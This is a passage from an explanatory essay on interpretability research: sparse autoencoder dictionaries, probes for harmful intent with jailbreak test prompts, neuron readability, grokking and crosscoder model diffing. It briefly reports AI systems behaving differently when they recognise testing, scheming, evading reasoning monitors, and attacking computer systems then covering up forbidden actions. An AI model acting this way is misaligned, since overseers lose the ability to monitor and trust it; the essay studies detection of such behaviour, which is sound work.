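Making the dictionary larger adds new concepts and changes the old ones. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Anthropic's researchers call this *feature splitting*. The model was the same in all three cases, so the number of San Francisco concepts in the dictionary depends at least partly on the size the researchers chose. The number of squares on an Othello board, by contrast, is fixed at 64. If language models also have a fixed set of concepts,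 splitting makes it hard to tell when a dictionary contains all of them.

A second problem, *feature absorption*, is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "San Francisco" and "famous bridge" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and every passage about the Golden Gate Bridge activates both. If the dictionary has one feature for each direction, the sparsity penalty on those passages is 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activation at a strength of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to produce a bridge feature that includes the San Francisco direction, and the San Francisco feature does not activate on passages about the bridge.

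Anyone who used that feature to find passages about the city would miss those about its best-known landmark. The label would still look right, because it fits every passage on which the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues measured this kind of fit, which they call specificity. Sensitivity, meaning how reliably a feature fires on text that matches its label, matters at least as much for monitoring a model. They had much more trouble measuring it, because it is hard to produce an unbiased sample of matching text.

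In research notes on the method published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind list absorption among the flaws that keep dictionaries from capturing a true set of concepts. They add that it is unclear whether such a set exists. However, they credit one later design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, with substantial progress against absorption.

### What the scores measure

The standard quality scores could not show how serious these problems were. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical dictionary in which a huge number of features each detect one pair of adjacent words, while a few unreadable features do all the rebuilding of the activations. Its average label score would be excellent, since almost every feature has a perfect label. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it fires, which would lower this dictionary's score.

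Label scores also need to be compared with scores from an untrained network. The untrained copy of Othello-GPT showed that random weights still preserve some information about the input. Activations in a randomly initialised language model therefore differ from word to word, and a dictionary trained on them could contain features that fire on particular words and have labels that score fairly well. A label score is evidence about what the model learned only to the extent that it exceeds the score from an untrained network. This concern is weaker for features like the one for addition, whose activation depends on what a function does and which changes the model's answer when researchers force it on.

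Variance explained is also an unreliable guide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, so this result doesn't show that 91% of the Claude dictionary is wrong. But the 65% of variance explained for Claude 3 Sonnet is not reassuring, since a dictionary can apparently reach that level with most of its entries wrong.

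Researchers label a feature based on the passages that activate it, but these may not show how the feature affects the model's behaviour. A feature with a good label may have little effect when researchers steer with it. In the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. This suggests that labels should draw on how later parts of the network use a feature as well as on the text that activates it.

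### A plain probe does better

After spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's researchers tested them on a task unrelated to interpretability. Smith and colleagues chose to detect harmful intent, meaning whether the user wants help with something harmful, even if the model refuses. They used Gemma 2, a small open model with 9 billion parameters.

The team trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the harmful prompts contained *jailbreaks*, wording meant to get past a model's safeguards, and the jailbreaks in the test set did not appear in the training set. Other prompts looked harmful but were harmless, such as requests for synonyms of the key words in a nasty text. The researchers expected dictionary features to work better here, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit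 accidents of the training data than one that uses every number in the activation.

The team scored each classifier by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on held-out prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on the new kind. The best single dictionary feature did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could fit them, but its score fell more than the plain probe's on the new kind of prompt, although the team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

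A follow-up experiment helps explain this. The researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the probe's score by at most 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on the new ones. So the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct contained information about harmful intent, and that information mattered most on the new prompts.

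This doesn't prove that the dictionary's features are meaningless. Harmful intent may not be one of the model's basic concepts. A faithful dictionary would then have no single entry for it, and the probe would be detecting a blend of many entries. Smith and colleagues admit they became less sure that even a perfect dictionary should outperform the probe. Their objection is that if people need to detect harmful intent and the dictionary doesn't isolate it, the dictionary is the wrong tool for that job.

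Other teams got similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches over a wide range of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, the dictionaries did better only rarely, mainly where many of the labels were wrong. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues write that they had wanted the method to succeed, but promising early results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough alternative for comparison. Separate studies reported disappointing results for steering and for making models forget chosen material. An Anthropic team found dictionaries slightly better at detecting misuse of biology when it took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, but Kantamneni and colleagues showed that more flexible probes can generally match this.

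### Finding what nobody thought to probe for

A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must first suspect that the model represents the concept. Defenders of dictionaries respond to the negative results by pointing out that all of these comparisons started with a concept already chosen, which is when a dictionary is least needed.

While preparing data for the harmful-intent study, Smith and colleagues checked which features best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of the best was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. A linear probe would probably have learned this shortcut without anyone noticing. The team removed this and similar flaws before comparing the two methods, so the linear probe, which performed better, benefited somewhat from data cleaned using the features.

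Even this advantage is smaller than it first seems. Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws in other datasets without a dictionary, for instance by looking at the ordinary texts that a linear probe scored highest. The better examples of what dictionaries can reveal concern the models themselves. Researchers have used dictionaries to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that they sometimes plan their outputs ahead. In one exercise, a team trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal used a dictionary to help uncover it.

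On this evidence, a dictionary is useful for finding features worth investigating, but researchers then need a probe or an intervention built for the purpose to find out what those features represent. The model may still have learned a concept that has no feature in the dictionary.

### Two laboratories change their aims

The larger goal had been to understand models completely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared this to a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. The two laboratories that invested most visibly in feature dictionaries have since prioritized other work.

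Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, announced a turn away from complete reverse-engineering. The researchers were disappointed by how little progress such work had made, including their own. Models had also begun to show behaviour worth investigating directly, such as scheming and awareness of being tested, and most existing methods struggled with the long chains of reasoning and complex settings in which it appears. The researchers now want every project to demonstrate its value on a *proxy task*, a measurable problem that stands in for the real goal. They think they wasted much of their effort on dictionaries by trying to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, when nobody knew how a given error affected usefulness.

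Their leading example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers found a direction for this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Dictionary features did no better, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

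Google DeepMind keeps full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and says it should be judged, like everything else, by results on tasks. The obstacles it lists include a persistent approximation error in dictionaries and *self-repair*, in which other parts of a network compensate for an ablated one and make the result of the experiment harder to interpret.

One reader, replying under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected that the most important scientific advances rarely begin with a plan for their use, and that Newton or Darwin could not have passed a test that required one. A long-time sceptic of the field replied that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. The first objection is somewhat persuasive for the fifth test of tracking, an estimate of how much remains unread. Proxy tasks test whether a method can answer questions that somebody has thought to ask, and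 it's hard to design one that tests whether it can show how many questions are left. But the dictionaries that were supposed to supply this estimate had not done so either.

Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically focused on fully understanding neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had moved substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed focus more because of the models of 2026 than because of the failings of dictionaries. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading what it writes may miss more. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer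 systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was representing when it did so.

The team's current priorities are to detect misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey also keeps basic research on how models think and generalise, now at several levels of abstraction instead of mainly that of components. Dictionaries are one of the tools in this programme. Der, Kamath and Thompson call them valuable in the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* and introduce a "turn-averaged" version.

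## Whether single neurons can be read directly

Researchers built feature dictionaries largely because single neurons looked unreadable, as many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Neurons would otherwise be the obvious place to start, since they are working parts of the network and can be found without training a second one. The most famous example of a neuron with unrelated responses comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network, but one of the researchers who publicised the example now thinks they misread it.

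### Cat faces and car fronts

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed to explain image networks by studying individual neurons and the connections between them. In an early layer of InceptionV1, they found neurons that each detect curves at one angle, and they could read from the weights how the network builds these neurons out of simpler line and curve detectors. When they set the weights by hand according to this explanation, they got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

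Neuron 55 in layer 4e, deeper in the network, was a problem because it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To find out why, Olah and colleagues used feature visualization, in which a computer adjusts the pixels of an image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the researchers concluded that the neuron was not detecting "some subtle shared feature".

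Mixed neurons also make the connections between them hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relations, and nobody can examine those one at a time.

A second example suggested that the mixing served a purpose. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons.

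Researchers also could not skip the confusing neurons. DeepMind (2018) had deleted neurons one at a time and in groups, and found that the easily interpreted ones were no more important to a network's performance than the rest.

Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

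### A detector for V shapes

Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project, now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In his October 2026 essay, he argues that both InceptionV1 examples were mistakes.

The journalist 高 (2026) describes the new reading of the cat and car neuron in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. The old visualization method could use any pixels that raised the neuron's activity. The training data contains many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the images whether or not the neuron responded to them. Cammarata's team restricted the method to images that excite the earlier layers in the way real photographs do. They also looked at what suppresses the neuron most. They found that V shapes excite it, including the pointed faces of foxes, flames, and jets of water from a fireboat, while round things such as balls and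 wheels suppress it.

This is a better description than "cats and cars" because it covers suppression and cases missing from the original list. But a loose geometric description can be made to fit many things after the fact, and the furry legs from 2020 are a less obvious match for a V. A stricter test would measure the neuron's response to plain drawings of Vs and to cats and cars with the V shape removed. The hand-set weights for the curve detectors met an even higher standard.

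The team traced the signal through the car circuit and cut connections to see what changed. According to 高, they concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical. A car seen from the front fits this description as well as a dog does, and the information then passes to separate circuits for classifying cars and dogs. For the superposition account to hold, some later neuron would have to recover "car" from its particular mixture of dog neurons, but Cammarata reports that none does. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

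He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. He finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret, whereas researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the original's. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. Smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

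So a capable image network doesn't have to be tangled. The retrained network is weaker evidence about the original, whose deep layers are messy. But Cammarata says that when he follows the original's least readable neurons through training, they also spread to related concepts.

In the most direct test of superposition, the team cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run short of space, this one should have done so. Instead, the team reports that all ten neurons were readable and covered more. One neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

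This result is striking, but an early vision layer may be the wrong place to look for superposition. Superposition works only for features that are rarely active together, and most photographs contain many curves. It should therefore be heavy for rare, specific concepts but may be slight for common shapes.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata calls his alternative explanation *recursive generalization*. As a neuron develops, it adds new cases related to old ones, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would probably call the neuron an arbitrary mixture.

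If he is right, the grouping of things in one neuron is evidence of how the network relates them. Under superposition, the grouping would provide almost no such evidence, since many other combinations would have worked equally well. The difference matters less for monitoring a model, because a person who sees only that the neuron is active still doesn't know whether the text is about home repairs or contains a word with "iy" in it.

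To see how common such neurons are, the team examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. Neurons in this kind of model multiply two readings of the residual stream x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

contribution to the residual stream = activation × w

Here g, u and w are rows of learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. Because the second factor can be negative, the activation can be too. A neuron therefore has two *poles*, positive and negative, which may respond to different things. The team counted each pole separately.

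In this preliminary audit, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and the team did not yet understand another 2% to 4%. Cammarata acknowledges how much these figures depend on choices such as how far to look into weak activations and whether to count similar idioms in two languages as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The tools also make mistakes. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated jobs were really cases where "boat" was the next word, which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. After looking more closely at small samples of strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

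Cammarata says he included an overall number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. It should not be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023, because the two figures measure different things. A neuron counted toward the older figure only if a short explanation accounted for most of the variation in its activity. The newer figure is based on a judgement about how many jobs a pole has, and a pole can have one job even when the strength of its response is hard to predict.

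### Removing the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire co-written by Cammarata, tested descriptions of neurons more formally. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model has many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them.

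The team first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.00, for example, it would rise to about 2.06, and the probability given to the correct token would fall by about 6% on average. This is a modest increase, but an average over ordinary text can hide damage to particular abilities, and Tigges and colleagues describe a separate step for restoring the model's reasoning. That step uses "double-negative" activations, presumably those in which both factors of the formula above are negative.

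The 92.2% also leaves out part of the model. As inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out, the team kept 320 of the 4,096 expert neurons in a layer but did not touch the *shared expert*, which works on every token. If that is the same size as the others, 512 neurons, the share they kept was really

(320 + 512) ÷ (4,096 + 512) = 18%

which matches inneratom-ai's figure. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% limit.

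The reply's more important finding is that, across 23 open models, larger models within a family generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for one token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person who wants to follow what the model does with a token has to deal with all of those neurons, so the smaller share helps little.

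It is also unclear why expert neurons look so selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of the selectivity in those models may therefore come from sorting the inputs beforehand. This may not apply to the model that Goodfire used, whose router depends much less on which token it is handling.

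### What the descriptions predict

Tigges and colleagues then asked what each neuron does when it fires strongly. For many strong firings, they traced which earlier neurons caused the firing and which later ones used the result. They grouped firings with similar causes and uses into *modes*. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. A single mode can include texts on very different subjects if the network handles them in the same way, so this method can't establish that people would regard each mode as one concept.

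A small number of modes would not prove that neurons are special, because a random direction in the same space is also active on some texts and not others, and a clustering method might sort those texts into a few groups. The study therefore included random directions as a baseline. The useful measure is how much better neurons do than this baseline, but the study does not express its headline figures that way.

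The team next had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, and checked the descriptions in three ways.

| Test | Result | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: decide from the description whether a passage makes the neuron fire | 95% accuracy against random text | Whether the description separates the right texts from similar ones |
| Simulation: predict the activation at each token and put it into the model in place of the real one | Recovers 73% of the damage that can be restored | Weak activations, and what happens if many neurons are replaced together |
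| Writing: produce new text that fits the description | Stronger firing than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of text | What else makes the neuron fire |

Detection against random text is an easy test, and even a description that is too broad, such as "US states" for the Colorado neuron, might do quite well. Accuracy on a test with many positive examples can also be misleading if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand, and a judge using its description is right 95% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In a thousand passages, the judge will probably find the one real case but also raise about 50 false alarms.

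The simulation score is harder to earn, because it depends on the neuron's effect on the model:

share recovered = (loss without the neuron − loss with simulated activations) ÷ (loss without the neuron − lowest loss a simulation could reach)

A score of 0 means the description is no better than removing the neuron, and 1 means it does everything a simulation could. The descriptions scored 73%, so they clearly contain something the model uses. But the test covers only strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. Small errors may also add up when simulations replace thousands of neurons at once.

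The writing test comes close to the sensitivity check that was missing for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. But extreme responses need care, because the image that most strongly activated the cat and car neuron originally misled researchers.

### Two unrelated inputs, one output

Cammarata's results come from one company, Goodfire, but a second group reached similar conclusions by another method, which lends them support. The second group isn't fully independent of Goodfire, because it worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes Goodfire as Anthropic-backed.

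*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the Gospels, the fourth of which is John's. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. This shared effect is hard to see from the inputs alone, which look like a mixture of unrelated topics.

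Each neuron adds a multiple of a single fixed vector, w in the formula above, so a neuron that combined two unrelated concepts in that vector would tend to add both whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

This is good evidence against arbitrary packing inside single neurons. Whether it defeats superposition is another matter, because mixed neurons and superposition are different things. Imagine a network with two concepts and two neurons:

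neuron 1 = 0.71 × cat + 0.71 × car

neuron 2 = 0.71 × cat − 0.71 × car

Both neurons respond to more than one concept, even though the network has as many neurons as concepts and the two directions do not overlap. So the neuron that responds to both cats and cars is not enough to prove superposition.

Readable neurons don't rule out superposition either. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and each adds its own vector to a residual stream of only a few thousand numbers. If the neurons write many different concepts, the vectors for those concepts must overlap. Cammarata may well be right about how neurons come to combine things, while superposition remains a fair description of the residual stream.

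Single neurons are already useful for some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much like the dictionary features that Google DeepMind tested. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Neurons also make it easier to track what a model knows as it changes, because each neuron keeps its place in the network when developers train the model further. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after further training, which helped an auditor find behaviour that the training had hidden.

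### Ninety percent of the neurons and 0.01% of the workings

The essay impressed many readers, but several prominent researchers thought it promised too much. *Media Monitor* (2026) describes their reactions, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

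In October, it was reasonable to call the essay a "hunch", because it was presented as a working hypothesis. The word is less fair to the two studies that followed in November, which ran controlled tests, although neither tested the 90% figure directly. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that will test that figure directly.

Hilton's number and Cammarata's can both be roughly right because they count different things. Explaining a computation requires knowing both what the neurons respond to and how they affect one another. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token, which makes about 40 billion pairs. If researchers could describe every one of those neurons perfectly and had worked out a million of the connections, they would have covered 0.0025% of the pairs. Hilton may have had a different measure in mind, and many of the connections are surely too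 weak to matter. Still, the example shows that much of a computation can remain unexplained even when every neuron has been described, and it leaves out the attention heads. Cammarata regards the importance of combinations of neurons as an open question, according to *Media Monitor*.

Knowledge of a single fact is also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represented related concepts, so a person could read them, but no single neuron stored the fact. Someone with a complete list of neuron descriptions could therefore still be unable to tell whether the model has learned a particular fact.

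Such a list would still have one advantage over a dictionary, because the number of neurons is fixed, whereas researchers choose a dictionary's size. Anyone could count the neurons that still lack a good description. For the fifth test, an estimate of how much remains unread, researchers could then calculate the fraction of neurons left to describe. That fraction wouldn't cover the connections between neurons or what the model knows.

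The agents at Goodfire based their neuron descriptions on text they could find or write. The descriptions may be accurate for all of that text and still fail on unfamiliar input that makes the model do something new. This is a problem because interpretability research began partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had yet seen, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

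## Following what a network learns during training

Developers keep training their models, so a description of one version's features or neurons may not fit the next. The probes on AlphaZero followed chess concepts through a million training steps, but only concepts that people had chosen beforehand. The clearest account of a network learning something from start to finish comes from a network small enough for researchers to work out its whole method.

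### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 30 gives 17. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It quickly got all of those right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

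The network turns each number n into an angle:

angle of n = n × k × 360° ÷ 113

It does this for five values of k at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14, and ignoring full turns, the angle of 100 is 140.2° and the angle of 30 is 258.1°. The network works with the cosines and sines of these angles, A and B, and combines them with a school identity:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

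= (−0.77 × −0.21) − (0.64 × −0.98) = 0.79

A matching identity gives 0.62 for the sine. The two values are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is also the angle for the number 17. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because 113 steps around the circle make exactly 14 full turns.

It then scores every possible answer c by cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle of c, and adds up the scores for the five values of k. The right answer always scores 1. With k = 14 alone, 25 would score 0.998, which is almost as good, but the other circles rule it out:

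| k | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

The table weights the circles equally, but the real network weights them somewhat differently. A weighted sum of these cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the components of the outputs for the five values of k, the loss fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse. A sixth value was also prominent in the network's representation of the input numbers, but later parts of the network hardly used it.

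### Progress before the jump

Once they knew the method, the team could go back through training and measure how much of it was already in place:

restricted loss = loss after removing everything except the five key components

excluded loss = loss on the training pairs after removing only those five

For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising the training pairs without using the circles. Over the next 8,000 passes, the ordinary losses hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The rise in excluded loss means the network was coming to depend on the circles even for pairs it had already memorised.

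Test accuracy jumped only after that. Training included *weight decay*, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. Because the memorised solution needed larger weights than the general one, weight decay removed it once the general method worked. The memorised solution had presumably been spoiling the answers to new pairs. Test scores alone would not have revealed the 8,000 passes of steady progress.

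This is probably the best example of the fourth test of tracking, following a piece of knowledge as the model changes. But the team had to decode the finished network, largely by hand, before they knew which components to measure, and they could not predict when the jump would come. A November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. It also describes a theory that grokking is a competition between the memorising and general circuits. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses the general method after further training on too little data.

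### The clock and the pizza

A network can arrange numbers on the same circles and reach the same accuracy using a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. The method above, which they call the clock, has to multiply cosines and sines, which the attention heads make possible. When the team fixed the attention so that it could not do this multiplication, the network still put the numbers on circles and learned to add.

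It did so by averaging the two points. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The point halfway between 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. The network therefore only has to find which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint. That takes absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily.

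The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, though the answers are 8 and 10. The formulas show the same weakness:

clock score = cos(A + B − C)

pizza score = |cos((A − B) ÷ 2)| × cos(A + B − C)

In a pizza network, the score for the right answer should therefore depend on how far apart the two inputs are. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention but not in the standard one. Each circle works poorly for some pairs of inputs, but the other circles compensate. The pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

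When the team isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's outputs. The clock formula still explained about 75%, even though it describes a method this network doesn't use. A probe for the circles would not have distinguished the two methods either, since both the clock and pizza networks have them.

Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy used circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. So researchers would learn little about most of the other networks from the measures that worked so well for one, even though they all do the same sums.

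### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Nobody can yet decode a language model this completely, so researchers follow the features in a dictionary instead. One way is to train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that matching entries across these dictionaries is error-prone, because dictionaries trained from different random starting points learn partly different features.

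Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one dictionary on several versions of a model at once. In this *crosscoder*, each feature has a single strength on a given piece of text, computed from the activations of all the versions, but a separate direction in each version:

rebuilt activation in version v = cᵛ + f₁d₁ᵛ + f₂d₂ᵛ + …

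loss = reconstruction errors of all versions + λ × the sum over features of fᵢ × (‖dᵢ¹‖ + ‖dᵢ²‖ + …)

A feature counts as the same feature if it fires on the same texts, even if its direction changes between versions of the network. If one version lacks the feature, the penalty shrinks the length of its direction in that version to almost zero. The length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present in each version.

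Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this to two Pythia language models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the 154 published checkpoints of each model, including 20 from the first 10,000 of 143,000 training steps. Some features were present in the untrained network and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the model mainly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow each other.

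Around step 1,000, most features also turned sharply, ending up nearly at right angles to their old directions, and then kept turning slowly. Anyone tracking a feature by its direction at step 500 would have lost it, much as in the Othello network with shuffled labels.

Features that respond to the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. *Induction* features, which recognise a sequence that appeared earlier in the text and help to repeat what came next, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 features for complexity, and those that peaked later tended to get higher ratings. The correlation was only 0.31, so timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

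To check whether the features matter for behaviour, Ge and colleagues used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb must agree with a noun several words back. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the right verb, then ablated the most important ones. Ablating a few tens of features was enough to disrupt verb agreement, and keeping only a similar number was enough to recover it. Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features for the end of phrases like "near the desk". The feature that contributed most changed during training, so a model can keep an ability while the features that support it change.

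The findings above all come from Pythia models and simple tasks. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) also used Pythia, but trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints and paired features across checkpoints if their firing patterns had a correlation of at least 0.5. It found about 50 long-lived features in each of two models. What these features respond to was largely settled by step 1,000, long before their directions were. Ablating them all raised the larger model's loss by 0.52, compared with 0.14 for a similar number of broad features that had not lasted. The difference was less clear in the smaller model. The study counts an unpaired feature as newly born or dead, but some features may be unpaired because two dictionaries divided up the same activations differently.

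### Features that only looked new

Developers fine-tune a model after its main training, for instance to make it a chat assistant. To find out what this changed, they can compare the model's internals before and after fine-tuning, which is called *model diffing*. Anthropic likens it to the tools that let programmers review only the changed lines of a program.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on both the original and fine-tuned versions of Claude 3 Sonnet. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features seemed to belong only to the fine-tuned version, and about as many only to the original. The team could not readily interpret most of these features.

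Many such features may not be new at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trace the problem to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a feature contributes 1.00 to the chat model's activation and 0.15 to the base model's, and λ is 0.4. For each model, the crosscoder looks for the value that minimises

(true contribution − rebuilt contribution)² + 0.4 × rebuilt contribution

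The best value is the true contribution minus 0.2, or zero if that would be negative. This gives 0.80 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so a feature that fine-tuning made stronger looks as if fine-tuning created it.

The penalty also doesn't discourage splitting a shared feature into two entries, one for each model. A shared feature with strength 1 and directions of length 1 in both models adds 2λ to the loss. Two separate entries add λ each, for the same total. The team found pairs like this whose directions were identical.

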